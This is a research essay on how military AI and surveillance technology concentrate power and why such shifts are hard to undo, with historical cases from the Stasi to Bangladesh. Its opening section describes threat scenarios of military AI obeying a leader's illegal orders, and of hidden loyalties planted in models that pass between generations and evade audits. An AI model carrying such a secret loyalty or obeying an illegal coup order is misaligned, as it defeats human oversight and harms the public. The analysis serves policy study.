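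A leader could openly arrange for military AI systems to obey him. In one scenario described by researchers, a country buys robot soldiers during a tense confrontation with a rival. The head of state formally commands the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. When he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

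Military AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company who has replaced most of the research staff with AI could tell those systems to build one into the next generation of models. Each generation could then build it into the next, until the armed forces buy a system that has it. Military testers might miss it, particularly if only the company that made the system has enough expertise to examine it.

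A few executives or officials could have access to much more capable AI than anyone else. They could use it to design weapons quickly, hack and take over military robots, or plan a more traditional seizure of power, even if the armed forces had not already bought disloyal machines.

The argument starts from several observations. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Researchers have trained AI models to conceal their aims, although Forethought described AI deception in 2025 as basic and easy to detect. AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, so they already have a limited form of exclusive access. Armed forces are also vulnerable to cyberattacks.

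The steps from there to a coup are conjecture. They include robots replacing soldiers in large numbers, secret loyalties surviving careful audits and passing from one model to the next, someone gaining a lead so large that nobody can check them, and an attack capturing enough military machines at once. The researchers argue from incentives that armies afraid of falling behind will rush to deploy new systems, and that leaders will want systems that obey them. These arguments make the scenarios plausible but don't establish how likely they are.

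Ordinary soldiers may not be the main obstacle to a coup. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscript armies were no less likely than professional ones to overthrow democracies. Argentina had conscription during its coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973. French conscripts did refuse to join officers who tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, but this appears to be the exception. Officers' attitudes probably matter more, since officers are trained, organised and able to coordinate.

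Replacing privates with robots might do little to make a coup easier as long as the same officers stay in charge of them. The danger comes from letting one person bypass the officers, so it matters who can give the machines orders and how many people must agree. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments buy it from several suppliers. Forethought would also like systems to refuse illegal orders, but a weapon that can refuse a coup order has to judge what is legal, and may refuse a lawful order in the middle of a war. Of the three scenarios, open loyalty to a leader seems the most likely to me, because it needs no secrecy or technical lead over others, and a leader could get it through an ordinary procurement decision.

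### From hours to minutes

To prepare a target, analysts search satellite pictures and drone video, compare them with intercepted signals, and establish the coordinates. Others check for civilians and protected buildings nearby, choose a weapon and estimate the damage it will do. A commander, often with a lawyer's advice, then approves or rejects the strike. When each office uses its own software, people spend hours looking for files and copying details from one system to another.

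The Maven software puts these records on one screen, searches the images automatically and suggests which available weapon could hit which target. This can cut the searching and copying from hours to minutes, but it doesn't by itself make the judgements easier. An officer still needs about as long to work out whether the people in a courtyard are fighters, unless the officer spends less time on the question or relies on the software's answer.

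Published figures suggest that AI lets militaries identify targets with far fewer staff. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises could match the targeting operation of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system used in the 2021 war produced 100 a day.

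An American officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, he would have 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Some of the time saved may have been wasted before, but an officer who has 45 seconds will find it hard to notice an error that is not visible on the screen. Such figures come from or describe organisations that want the technology to look successful, and they measure how many targets an army produces rather than how many are correct.

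Speed also affects how political leaders decide whether to use force. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supported opposite sides in many smaller wars without fighting each other directly. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that this was partly because leaders had hours to make decisions and talk to each other. They expect faster AI-assisted operations to reduce that time, though they also think AI could help with crisis management. Their estimates are judgements based on past cases, and the two superpowers came close to war several times even with hours to decide. Still, a president with ten minutes to respond will probably consult fewer people than one with a day, and rely more on the officers and software that prepared the options.

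### War without one's own casualties

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who would have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. Drones and other remote weapons could weaken this restraint. If a war kills none of their own country's soldiers, voters may follow it less closely, and legislators may leave the decision to use force to the executive.

There is good evidence that leaders lose votes over war casualties. In *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007), David Karol and Edward Miguel found that George W. Bush lost more support in the 2004 presidential election in states that had suffered more casualties in Iraq. They estimate that he would have won nearly 2 per cent more of the national vote without the roughly 10,000 American dead and wounded. The lost votes were not enough to remove him from office.

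Public support for a war also depends on who might have to fight. In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky asked Americans about a possible war and varied whether the army would draft soldiers. Support was lower with a draft, mainly because people were concerned about their own interests. An all-volunteer army already removes part of this restraint, and sending machines instead of soldiers would remove more of it.

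Voters care about more than casualties, though. *Success Matters* (2005/06), by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, found that Americans tolerated losses in Iraq much better when they expected the war to succeed. A failing drone war could therefore become unpopular too. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, tested the effect of drones more directly through survey experiments with Americans. It concluded that drones do influence support for military action, but in more complicated ways than critics had assumed. A small change in survey answers also doesn't show that a government would start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

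The evidence on legislatures is more worrying. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya beyond that limit without approval. It told Congress that the law did not apply, partly because the operation involved no American ground troops and no sustained exchange of fire. The House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but on the same day it rejected, by 238 to 180, a bill to cut off most of the funding, and the bombing continued.

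Crewed aircraft carried out much of the Libya campaign, so the case concerns remote force in general rather than AI. It shows that a lack of casualties among a president's own troops can help him legally as well as politically, because when a law depends on the word "hostilities", he can argue that a one-sided bombing campaign doesn't qualify. Any weapon that further reduces the risk to the attacker's troops makes that argument easier to repeat.

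Unmanned systems can make it easier to start using force, but they can also make it easier to stop before it escalates. Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, and President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike that would have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a machine. He would have faced more pressure to strike if a pilot had died. Making force easier to start seems to matter more for democratic control, because it concerns wars that a government chooses, while restraint depends on how a particular leader reacts in a crisis.

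### Expensive weapons and cheap drones

Whether military AI widens the gap between strong and weak states depends largely on how hard it is to adopt. Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains the spread of weapons by whether states have enough money and a military organisation that can change its training, careers and way of fighting to suit the new weapon. Horowitz calls this combination adoption capacity. When a weapon requires a lot of money and organisational change, few states adopt it and the early adopters keep their advantage for longer.

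Aircraft carriers are the standard example of a weapon that is hard to adopt. A carrier costs billions of dollars, and a navy also needs decades of practice at flying from ships, protecting them and supplying them at sea. Almost any armed group can afford the explosives for suicide bombing, but some established groups, including the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, never took it up because it did not suit their organisation and habits. Younger groups found it easier to adopt. A weapon's low price therefore doesn't guarantee that every group will adopt it, and large, experienced organisations can be slow to do so.

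Small drones cost much less than aircraft carriers and, at least for simple attacks, require much less organisation. In Ukraine, soldiers steer racing-style drones by video link and crash them into vehicles, trenches and people. A typical drone costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year, after buying more than 1.5 million in 2024. The country had no comparable drone industry before the full-scale invasion of 2022.

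AI has a limited role in most of these drones. Jamming often breaks the video link in the last few hundred metres, so some models have software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and flies the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If so, an army would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A person still picks the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. However, the added software is cheap, and drones that find their own targets would mainly require better recognition and commanders' permission.

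Cheap drones can do serious damage to a great power. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 of them from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and around ten of those were destroyed. Some of the aircraft were bombers that Russia can no longer build. The operation took about a year and a half to prepare, which also supports Horowitz's point about organisation. Few of the groups that could buy 117 drones could also smuggle them thousands of kilometres into Russia and launch them on the same day.

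Armed groups have learned simpler techniques. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the rise in attacks began before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues say that human skill has spread so far, not knowledge of AI. This is an important limit on what can be inferred about AI from the Mexican attacks, because a skilled pilot takes time to train and can attack only one place at a time. Software that replaced the pilot would remove those limits for any group that could get it.

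Large states benefit from cheap drones as well. Russia has built factories for long-range attack drones, and Ukraine's air force counted more than 800 Russian drones and decoys in one night in September 2025. When both sides can make the same inexpensive weapon, the side with more factories, workers and components can make more of it. Ukraine has also relied heavily on parts from China, which gives the Chinese government some influence over both armies. Drones have made it much harder for Russia to conquer Ukraine without making the two countries militarily equal.

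### Who gains and who loses?

Inside a state, military AI mostly concentrates power. It reduces the number of soldiers and targeting staff who might refuse an order, question a strike or tell a journalist about it. War without casualties also moves power from legislatures to the executive. The evidence is strongest for the reduction in staff and the shift to the executive. It is weakest for coups carried out by machines, which would be the most extreme form of concentration.

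Military AI has mixed effects on the balance of power between states. Cheap drones disperse power by letting smaller countries and armed groups destroy things that only a large air force could once reach. Targeting systems like Maven concentrate power because they are most useful to a state with satellites, intercepted communications, secure networks and many weapons to match to targets. A great power can also buy both, while a cartel can afford only the drones.

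Drones have given more power to organisations that can buy, fly and maintain them, but this does not offset the concentration of power within a country. Ukraine's drones help protect Ukrainians from Russia, but would not protect them from a future Ukrainian government that controlled the same drones. In Mexico, the cartels' drones are a new danger to people in the affected areas. Unarmed protesters, who depend on soldiers being reluctant to shoot, have gained almost nothing from the spread of drones.

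## Why are such shifts hard to undo?

Scholars have proposed several reasons why a government that has gained power over protesters, or an army that has learned to fight with fewer soldiers, might not return to the old arrangement, even though it could in principle. Each reason depends on particular conditions, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Crises

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government. In his account, government grows at a steady rate until a war or depression makes it expand suddenly. It stays large during the crisis, shrinks afterwards, and then resumes normal growth from a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. The cutback is incomplete partly because the crisis changes what people think government should do, and some stop objecting to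 powers they would once have rejected. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) describes the ratchet effect as a framework covering ideology, constraints on government and crisis.

Detecting a ratchet requires comparing government after a crisis with what it would have been without the crisis, not only with what it was before. Suppose a state employs 1,000 surveillance staff and adds 2 per cent a year in peacetime. Without a war, it would have about 1,220 staff ten years later. If a war raises the number to 3,000 and it falls back to 1,200 by then, there has been no ratchet, even though the staff is larger than before the war. If it falls only to 1,500, there may have been one. According to a statement of the theory published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, the retrenchment after a crisis must be genuine but incomplete. Evidence that a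 government gave up many of its wartime powers therefore doesn't refute Higgs.

The ratchet effect needs a crisis, and many surveillance systems begin without one. San Diego bought its streetlights to save energy.

### New uses and costly exits

Function creep can entrench a system in ordinary times. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each new use looks like a small extension of the last, so opponents never have a single decision to contest, even though the system ends up doing something different in kind. Each new use also adds a user whose agreement may be needed to remove the system. Suppose three departments share a camera network, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance in any year of being willing to give it up. If all three must agree,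 the chance falls to 0.8 per cent. Function creep is strongest when data are easy to reuse and new purposes don't require permission.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson offers a more general theory of why changing course becomes harder over time. He illustrates it with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first three draws are all red, the urn holds four red balls and one black, and the next draw has an 80 per cent chance of being red. The proportions eventually settle, but nobody can predict where. They depend heavily on the chance results of the early draws and very little on later ones.

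Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that make a technology behave like this:

- High set-up costs. Once a city has paid for poles, cables and cameras, another use of them costs little.
- Learning. Officers and analysts get better at using a system the longer they have it.
- Coordination. A targeting system is more useful to an army unit when neighbouring units and allies use the same one.
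- Expectations. Suppliers and recruits prepare for the system they expect to win, which helps it win.

A cheap face-search licence like the one Argentina bought barely meets the first of the four conditions, while a military network that connects satellites, headquarters and weapons meets all of them.

Governments keep such systems because the old investment still produces benefits, while any alternative would need a large new investment before it worked as well. People often attribute this to sunk costs, meaning money that governments have spent and cannot recover, but Pierson thinks the term is misleading because economists regard sunk costs as irrelevant to a rational choice. Officials may also keep a useless system to avoid admitting that they wasted money, but this is a weaker obstacle because their successors can blame them for the waste.

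The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets seldom get stuck with a bad technology when a better one is available, because investors who see that an option will pay off in the long run can finance it and keep the profits. Pierson accepts that this objection has considerable merit for firms but argues that it has much less force in politics. A police force with a wasteful camera network, for example, doesn't lose its residents to a rival force. Politicians also have short time horizons, and political institutions usually make rules harder to change than to keep.

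### Agencies, suppliers and rivals

An agency that runs a surveillance system gains staff and influence from it, and a contractor gains revenue, so both have strong reasons to defend it. The harm may be spread over millions of people who each lose a little privacy. Pierson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that people tend to leave political work to others when they will share in the benefits anyway. The agency and the contractor don't have this problem because they are already organised. They are less likely to keep the system when the harm falls heavily on a group that can organise, or when another agency wants the same budget.

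Pierson cites a study by Theda Skocpol as evidence that established groups last. The study covered American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years. This is modest support for the theory, because the study selected groups that had already been very successful, and about half of the 40 still fell below the threshold sooner.

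Military systems are even harder to give up, because a state that does so may make its rival stronger. Suppose two states would both prefer that neither had autonomous weapons, but each would be worst off if only the other had them. Each then has a reason to keep them whatever the other does. An agreement to give them up would work only if each state could check that the other was complying. Inspectors can count aircraft carriers, but targeting software is much easier to copy or hide, and the same drone may be autonomous or remotely piloted depending on the software installed.

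This obstacle is much weaker for domestic surveillance, because a city that bans face recognition doesn't become vulnerable to attack by a neighbouring city. Officials may still cite foreign rivals to defend a domestic programme, so it is worth asking what the rival would gain if the programme ended.

### Secrecy and the power to block reversal

People can't campaign against a programme they have never heard of, and legislators can't easily judge one when they see only the successes its operators choose to disclose. Even without secrecy, Pierson argues, it is hard to learn from mistakes in politics, because no price or profit figure shows that a policy is failing, its effects may take years to appear, and people tend to filter out information that contradicts their beliefs. Secrecy makes learning harder still by removing much of the information that remains.

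Secrecy protects a system only as long as no court, committee or leaker reveals what it does. The roughly ten million retrievals in Buenos Aires became public because a court could demand the records. People who discover a hidden programme may also distrust its operators more than if they had known about it from the start.

The most serious obstacle is that the people who would lose from a reversal may be able to prevent it. Pierson argues that those with political authority can use it to change the rules in their favour, so that a small advantage grows into a large one. At first they have to defeat their opponents openly. Later, opponents stop trying because they expect to lose, so a lack of protest is poor evidence that they consent to the arrangement. Eventually some may come to accept it.

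Surveillance can make a power shift harder to undo because it helps its owner find the people who would organise the opposition. Xu found that Chinese counties with new street cameras detained more political prisoners, which is consistent with this. But the owner also needs some control over the people who could reverse the shift. An American police chief can lobby a city council to keep the cameras, but cannot arrest the councillors who vote against them. A ruler who controls the police, the courts and the legislature has far more ways to block a reversal.

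### The case against the ratchet

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the idea that emergencies steadily increase executive power. They were responding to civil libertarians who want courts to be as strict in an emergency as in normal times, partly on the grounds that powers granted in an emergency outlast it.

Their main objection is that the theory lacks a mechanism that would let executive power rise during an emergency and then keep it from falling. If a majority can grant a power, it isn't obvious why a later majority couldn't take it away. The theory also seems to assume people are short-sighted. If emergency powers predictably became permanent, voters and legislators should see this coming and either refuse them or attach limits.

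Posner and Vermeule also think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. A large industrial country might have acquired a powerful executive without any wars. They add that people who believe in the ratchet ignore trends in the opposite direction, such as the growth of individual rights. They are equally sceptical of an optimistic ratchet in which emergencies keep expanding liberty.

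Some examples support the two professors' view. Courts began to strike down the Bush administration's practices for detaining unlawful combatants within five years of the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *Executive Action*, a Washington Examiner review of the professors' 2007 book on the subject. The review also quotes Abraham Lincoln, who said in defence of military arrests during the Civil War that he could no more believe Americans would lose their liberties for good than that a man would keep taking emetics (drugs that cause vomiting) after he had recovered. Even a critical review from the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, called the professors' arguments on the ratchet and related claims cogent.

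A power may also persist for good reasons. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) accept the legal scholar Mark Tushnet's point that emergencies provide information. The 2001 attacks showed that hijackers were willing to die and able to fly the planes, and people who supported tighter security afterwards may have done so because they had learned more about the danger. Vermeule (2008) therefore thinks the right test is whether executives gain more authority in emergencies than rational legislators would give them, not whether they gain any, since they usually do.

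The professors go further and argue that emergencies often improve society by breaking up an unjust status quo. They credit the American Civil War with freeing the slaves, and note that states have often extended the vote during or after wars because soldiers demanded it.

### How strong is the objection?

The objection succeeds against the claim that state power only ever grows. It is less effective against Higgs, who expects a large but incomplete cutback after each crisis.

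It is fair to ask for a mechanism, and the causes described above provide one in some cases. A later majority can repeal a law, but it may not know what an agency is doing under that law, and its members may depend on the agency for advice. Bradley (2013) also raises the concern that expanding authority in an emergency may create precedents that distort the law in normal times. Voters may also rationally grant a lasting power because they expect it to harm other people, such as foreign students who can't vote. Lincoln's comparison is weak for the same reason, because his patient both takes the drug and feels sick, while officials who watch other people don't feel the effects themselves.

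If technology has driven the growth of executive power, as the rival explanation holds, AI that makes surveillance cheaper could increase that power further even without an emergency. The argument linking military service to voting rights also becomes weaker as armies need fewer soldiers.

Posner and Vermeule mainly discussed American constitutional law, where courts and elections can challenge the executive. They seem largely right that legal powers can be reduced again in that setting, although the data and equipment may remain after a legal power ends. Their argument is much weaker for a state whose ruler controls the courts and can arrest the opposition.

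Better evidence could help settle the dispute. Researchers would need to list every emergency power that governments adopted, including the forgotten ones, and record when each ended, if ever, because a list of only the powers that still exist would make persistence look normal. They would also need to check whether powers continued under other laws after an emergency formally ended. France declared a state of emergency for 12 days after the Paris attacks of 2015 and kept renewing it until 2017, according to Temple University. Its expiry was not a full reversal, because a law of October 2017 had already written versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

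Comparing countries could test whether crises contribute to the growth of government at all. If long-term trends explain that growth, governments should grow about as much in countries that avoid a crisis as in those that don't. Econlib (2014), an economics website, hosted a debate about Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still built a large state. One commenter replied that the wars had been crises for Sweden too, and that its government had shrunk only partly after 1945. Another observed that some key steps towards bigger government, including the American income tax amendment, came just before the First World War. These are only blog comments, but they show how hard it is to find a country untouched by a major crisis.

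The most useful test would compare surveillance powers that respond to similar threats but differ in how much their holders can influence renewal. If the powers end when the threat fades, regardless of who holds them, Posner and Vermeule have the better explanation. If they last longer where the holder controls the relevant information or can punish opponents, that influence would be a mechanism for the ratchet.

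### A model of falling opposition

A small model can illustrate why the holder's influence matters so much. Its numbers are not estimates for any real system.

If a power has the same chance of reversal, *h*, every year, its half-life (the time by which it has an even chance of having ended) is ln 2 / −ln(1−*h*). The half-life is about 13.5 years if *h* is 5 per cent and about 138 years if *h* is 0.5 per cent. Reversal comes eventually in both cases, but a reversal after 138 years is too late to help anyone who was alive when the power began.

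Now suppose the holder can gradually weaken the opposition, so that the reversal rate after *t* years is *h*₀·exp(−*kt*). Here *h*₀ is the rate at the start and *k* is how fast it falls. A constant rate adds up to an ever larger total as the years pass, which is why reversal is certain in the end. A rate that falls in this way adds up to only *h*₀/*k* over all future time, and the chance that reversal never comes is exp(−*h*₀/*k*). With a starting rate of 0.05, the chance that the power is still in force is:

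| Reversal rate | After 10 years | After 50 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 61% | 8% | 0% |
| Falls about 2% a year (*k* = 0.02) | 64% | 21% | 8% |
| Falls about 5% a year (*k* = 0.05) | 67% | 40% | 37% |

The chance that a power shift becomes permanent depends on how fast the holder disables the opposition relative to how likely reversal was at the start, so doubling both leaves that chance unchanged. A government that weakens its critics slowly may still keep a power forever if reversal was unlikely to begin with. A sunset clause could help by making reversal more likely in the early years, before the opposition has weakened much.

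Researchers can learn very little from the first ten years about which case applies, because the chances of survival are 61, 64 and 67 per cent, which are too close to tell apart with a few dozen examples. Longer records would be hard to interpret for a different reason. If legislatures rarely repealed old powers, the holders might have disabled their opponents, or the least useful or least popular powers might already have been repealed. To tell which, researchers would need direct evidence that opponents had been disabled, such as arrests of organisers or changes to voting rules.

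The model also leaves out sudden collapse. Assad's fall in 2024 ended his government's control within days, however well his agencies had suppressed the opposition before. A constant 0.5 per cent yearly chance of such a collapse would eventually end any hold on power, but the half-life from this cause alone would again be about 138 years. Whether advanced AI could remove even that chance is a separate question.

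Reversals can also fail to last, as San Diego's new streetlight cameras show. If a city had a 5 per cent chance each year of giving up a system, and a 10 per cent chance each year of buying it back once it was gone, the system would be running two-thirds of the time over the long run.

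## What happened when earlier surveillance systems were dismantled?

A few governments have given up surveillance systems that covered much of the population, and one lost its system in a revolution. Elsewhere, new rulers or an occupying army inherited the files and machines. A system's legal authority, machines, data and effects on people seldom ended at the same time.

### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was among the largest surveillance agencies ever to close. In 1989 it employed about 91,000 people in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants. It also had about 189,000 unofficial informers, who reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes their families.

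After the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, the East German government tried to save the Stasi by giving it a new name and a smaller role, while officers began to burn and shred files. On 4 December, people in Erfurt who suspected this occupied the local Stasi office, and people in other towns soon did the same. Protesters entered the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990, after the government had agreed to dissolve the agency without a successor. The Stasi lost its legal authority and its offices within a few months, and most of its staff lost their jobs.

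The protesters disagreed about what to do with the Stasi's data. It could prove what the Stasi had done, but another secret service could also use it. In February 1990 the Central Round Table, where the opposition negotiated with the old government, approved the destruction of magnetic tapes and disks of personal data, which a new owner could have searched quickly. It also let the foreign-intelligence branch dissolve itself, and that branch destroyed most of its records. About 111 kilometres of files survived, along with some 16,000 sacks of torn paper.

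A law of December 1991 put these files under a special federal authority, let people read what the Stasi had written about them, and limited how the police and intelligence services could use the files. People have since made more than three million requests to see their files. Public employers also used the archive to check whether their staff had been informers. Germany took the files away from the people who had collected them but kept the data, so practical reversal was incomplete, though some accountability became possible.

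The Stasi's effects on people lasted much longer than the agency itself. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, measured these effects using differences in the number of informers across East Germany. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, because each district had its own Stasi office and some offices recruited more heavily than others. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched counties could mislead, since the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state.

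Suppose two adjoining counties have similar farms, towns and incomes, but because they belong to different districts, one has five informers per thousand inhabitants and the other three. If people in the first county trust each other less twenty years later, the extra informers are a plausible cause. The study also uses an instrumental variable, so it relies only on the part of a county's informer numbers that can be predicted from recruitment elsewhere in the same district. This removes differences in informer numbers that arose because one county was unusually troublesome.

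Lichter and colleagues found that more spying led to lasting losses of trust in other people and in institutions. People from more heavily watched counties also had lower incomes and more unemployment after reunification, and fewer were self-employed. An earlier version of the paper, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), also reported less social activity and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

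This is the best evidence that surveillance can do harm long after it stops. But district governments also had policies unrelated to recruiting spies, so differences at district borders could partly reflect the lasting effects of those policies. In comparisons between places, some of the economic loss may come from enterprising people moving away. The design also compares more spying with less, so it can't be used to estimate the total harm the Stasi did to East Germany.

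It is also uncertain how far the result applies to cameras and software. An informer was often a friend or colleague, so discovering one gave people a reason to distrust those around them. Cameras give people less reason to do so, though they may still reduce trust in the state.

### Britain's two identity-card schemes

Britain introduced identity cards in September 1939 for conscription, rationing and security, and registered more than 40 million people. The cards stayed in use after the war, and by one count 39 government agencies were using the records in 1950. That December a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock, a motorist in north London, who refused to show his card. The courts convicted him, but in 1951 the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for routinely demanding cards under a law that Parliament had passed for wartime. A new Conservative government abolished the cards in February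 1952.

The data survived in the new National Health Service, which had already begun to use the register to keep track of patients. People's wartime identity numbers became their health-service numbers. Police lost the power to demand a card in the street, which people had objected to, but the record-keeping they found useful continued under another name.

Britain dismantled its next identity card scheme more thoroughly. A 2006 law created cards linked to a National Identity Register, which would hold fingerprints and photographs. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both campaigned against the scheme and repealed the law after forming a government in 2010. Only about 15,000 people had cards. In February 2011 the government announced that it had wiped and shredded around 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes.

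Even this dismantling had limits. Many migrants from outside Europe still had to obtain biometric residence permits, though they did not have to carry them, and the state kept its database of passport photographs. Privacy International and Big Brother Watch, two campaign groups, reported in 2025 that British police had made 417 face-recognition searches of the passport database in 2023, up from two in 2020. The government had destroyed one register of faces, but software later allowed police to use an older collection for a similar purpose. In September 2025 a later British government announced plans for a national digital identity.

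### The Dutch population register

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card listing every resident's address, family and religion, and used the cards for ordinary administration. Jacob Lentz, the official in charge of the registers, was proud of their accuracy and continued to improve them after Germany invaded in May 1940. He designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, and a central office in The Hague kept a duplicate record of each one.

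In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people did, and officials could check the forms against the existing cards. Amsterdam's city administration then drew a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. The Germans classed roughly 140,000 people as fully Jewish, and they and their helpers killed about 102,000 of them, or nearly three-quarters. The share was about 40 per cent in Belgium and about 25 per cent in France.

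The register made it easier to find people, but it can't explain the whole difference. Historians also point to the unusually strong position of the SS in the occupation government, the obedience of Dutch officials and police, and the difficulty of hiding or escaping in a small, flat country. France and Belgium differed from the Netherlands in all these ways, so comparing the three countries can't isolate the effect of the register.

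In March 1943 resistance fighters dressed as policemen blew up part of the Amsterdam registry, but they destroyed only about 15 per cent of the cards, and deportations had already been under way for eight months. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the duplicates, burning some of them and killing about 60 people. The Dutch state had kept its records in two places, which made them reliable but also hard to destroy.

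### Biometric records in Afghanistan

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and inherited an unusually large set of biometric systems. The United States had used handheld scanners since the 2000s to record people's irises, fingerprints and faces. This had a reasonable military purpose. A former intelligence officer told PRI (2021), an American public-radio network, that enrolling detainees helped stop people who had planted bombs from joining the Afghan forces or working on coalition bases. But the American database grew to cover at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including Afghans who worked for the United States.

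Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, examined six systems, including the national identity card, the American database, and payroll records for soldiers, police, spies and judges. Some of the payroll records listed relatives and home addresses.

The Taliban captured some scanners and tried to use at least one. A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban detained him for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his irises, took his fingerprints and said they would kill him if the result showed he had been in the military. The device found no match, although he had served. The scanners can store only several thousand of the 2.5 million profiles, so the failure may mean only that his record was not on that device.

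Access to the central databases is much less certain. A former official said the Taliban could use the army and police payroll system. But a former government adviser, citing ministry technology officers and a senior employee of the contractor, said staff lost access a week before Kabul fell. Those sources believed the United States had removed the servers. Human Rights Watch could not confirm whether the Taliban had opened the intelligence agency's payroll files, and nobody has established whether they can use the Afghan police's biometric database. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* also concluded that the Taliban's access to the data in general is uncertain.

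A former Special Operations official told The Intercept that the Taliban lacked the equipment to use the data, but that Pakistan's intelligence service had that equipment. The claim about the Taliban is doubtful, because journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters had used scanners to identify members of the security forces on buses and had then killed them.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that these systems helped the Taliban harm people. Taliban members looking for a judge known for her work on domestic violence went to her mother's house, and the judge said that only the Supreme Court's payroll system held that address. Other judges said that fingerprints helped the Taliban identify a colleague who was renewing his passport. But neighbours, defectors and paper files could have provided some of the same information. Human Rights Watch documented that the Taliban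 killed or forcibly disappeared 47 former members of the security forces between August and October 2021, but this does not show how the Taliban found them.

Some Afghans had protected themselves by giving false information. Five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had not given their real profession when they applied for an identity card, and a deputy commander had registered as a farmer. They could not falsify their iris scans, however, so anyone with a scanner and another list could still identify them.

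### Bangladesh's monitoring centre

A mass uprising forced Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, to flee the country in August 2024. Her government had intercepted calls and internet traffic through the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC). According to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA (2025), the police, two intelligence services and the Rapid Action Battalion, a security force, were connected to the NTMC, and a 2001 telecommunications law allowed interception without a warrant.

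Opponents of the system seemed to have a good chance of ending it. A United Nations report called for the NTMC's dissolution, as Transparency International's Bangladesh branch noted in The Daily Star's *State must move away from excessive surveillance*. Activists also wanted the government to recover and destroy the intercepted material, according to The Business Standard's *Legal action urged for phone tapping during AL govt*, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

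The Daily Star (2025) reported that the centre spent 9.04 billion taka between 2016 and 2024, or about 75 million dollars at 2025 exchange rates. More than half of that went on one interception platform.

Officials also reportedly fought to keep their powers. In DigiBanglaTech's *Citizens Call for Swift Approval of Telecom Amendment Ordinance, Seek NTMC Dissolution*, a group of citizens alleged that the head of a state agency had complained in November 2025 that the country's surveillance capabilities were being weakened. They also said a separate draft law would have restructured the centre under a new name. These claims come from campaigners and are partly based on press reports, but they are consistent with how one would expect an agency with staff and influence to lose to behave.

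In December 2025 Bangladesh's interim government approved an ordinance replacing the NTMC with a Centre for Information Support, which would need permission from a semi-judicial council before intercepting anything, according to The Financial Express' *Internet shutdowns ruled out as NTMC dissolved*. The Global Network Initiative warned in its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* that the reforms risked legitimising extensive surveillance without adequate safeguards. The government issued the ordinance on 5 February 2026, shortly before it left office.

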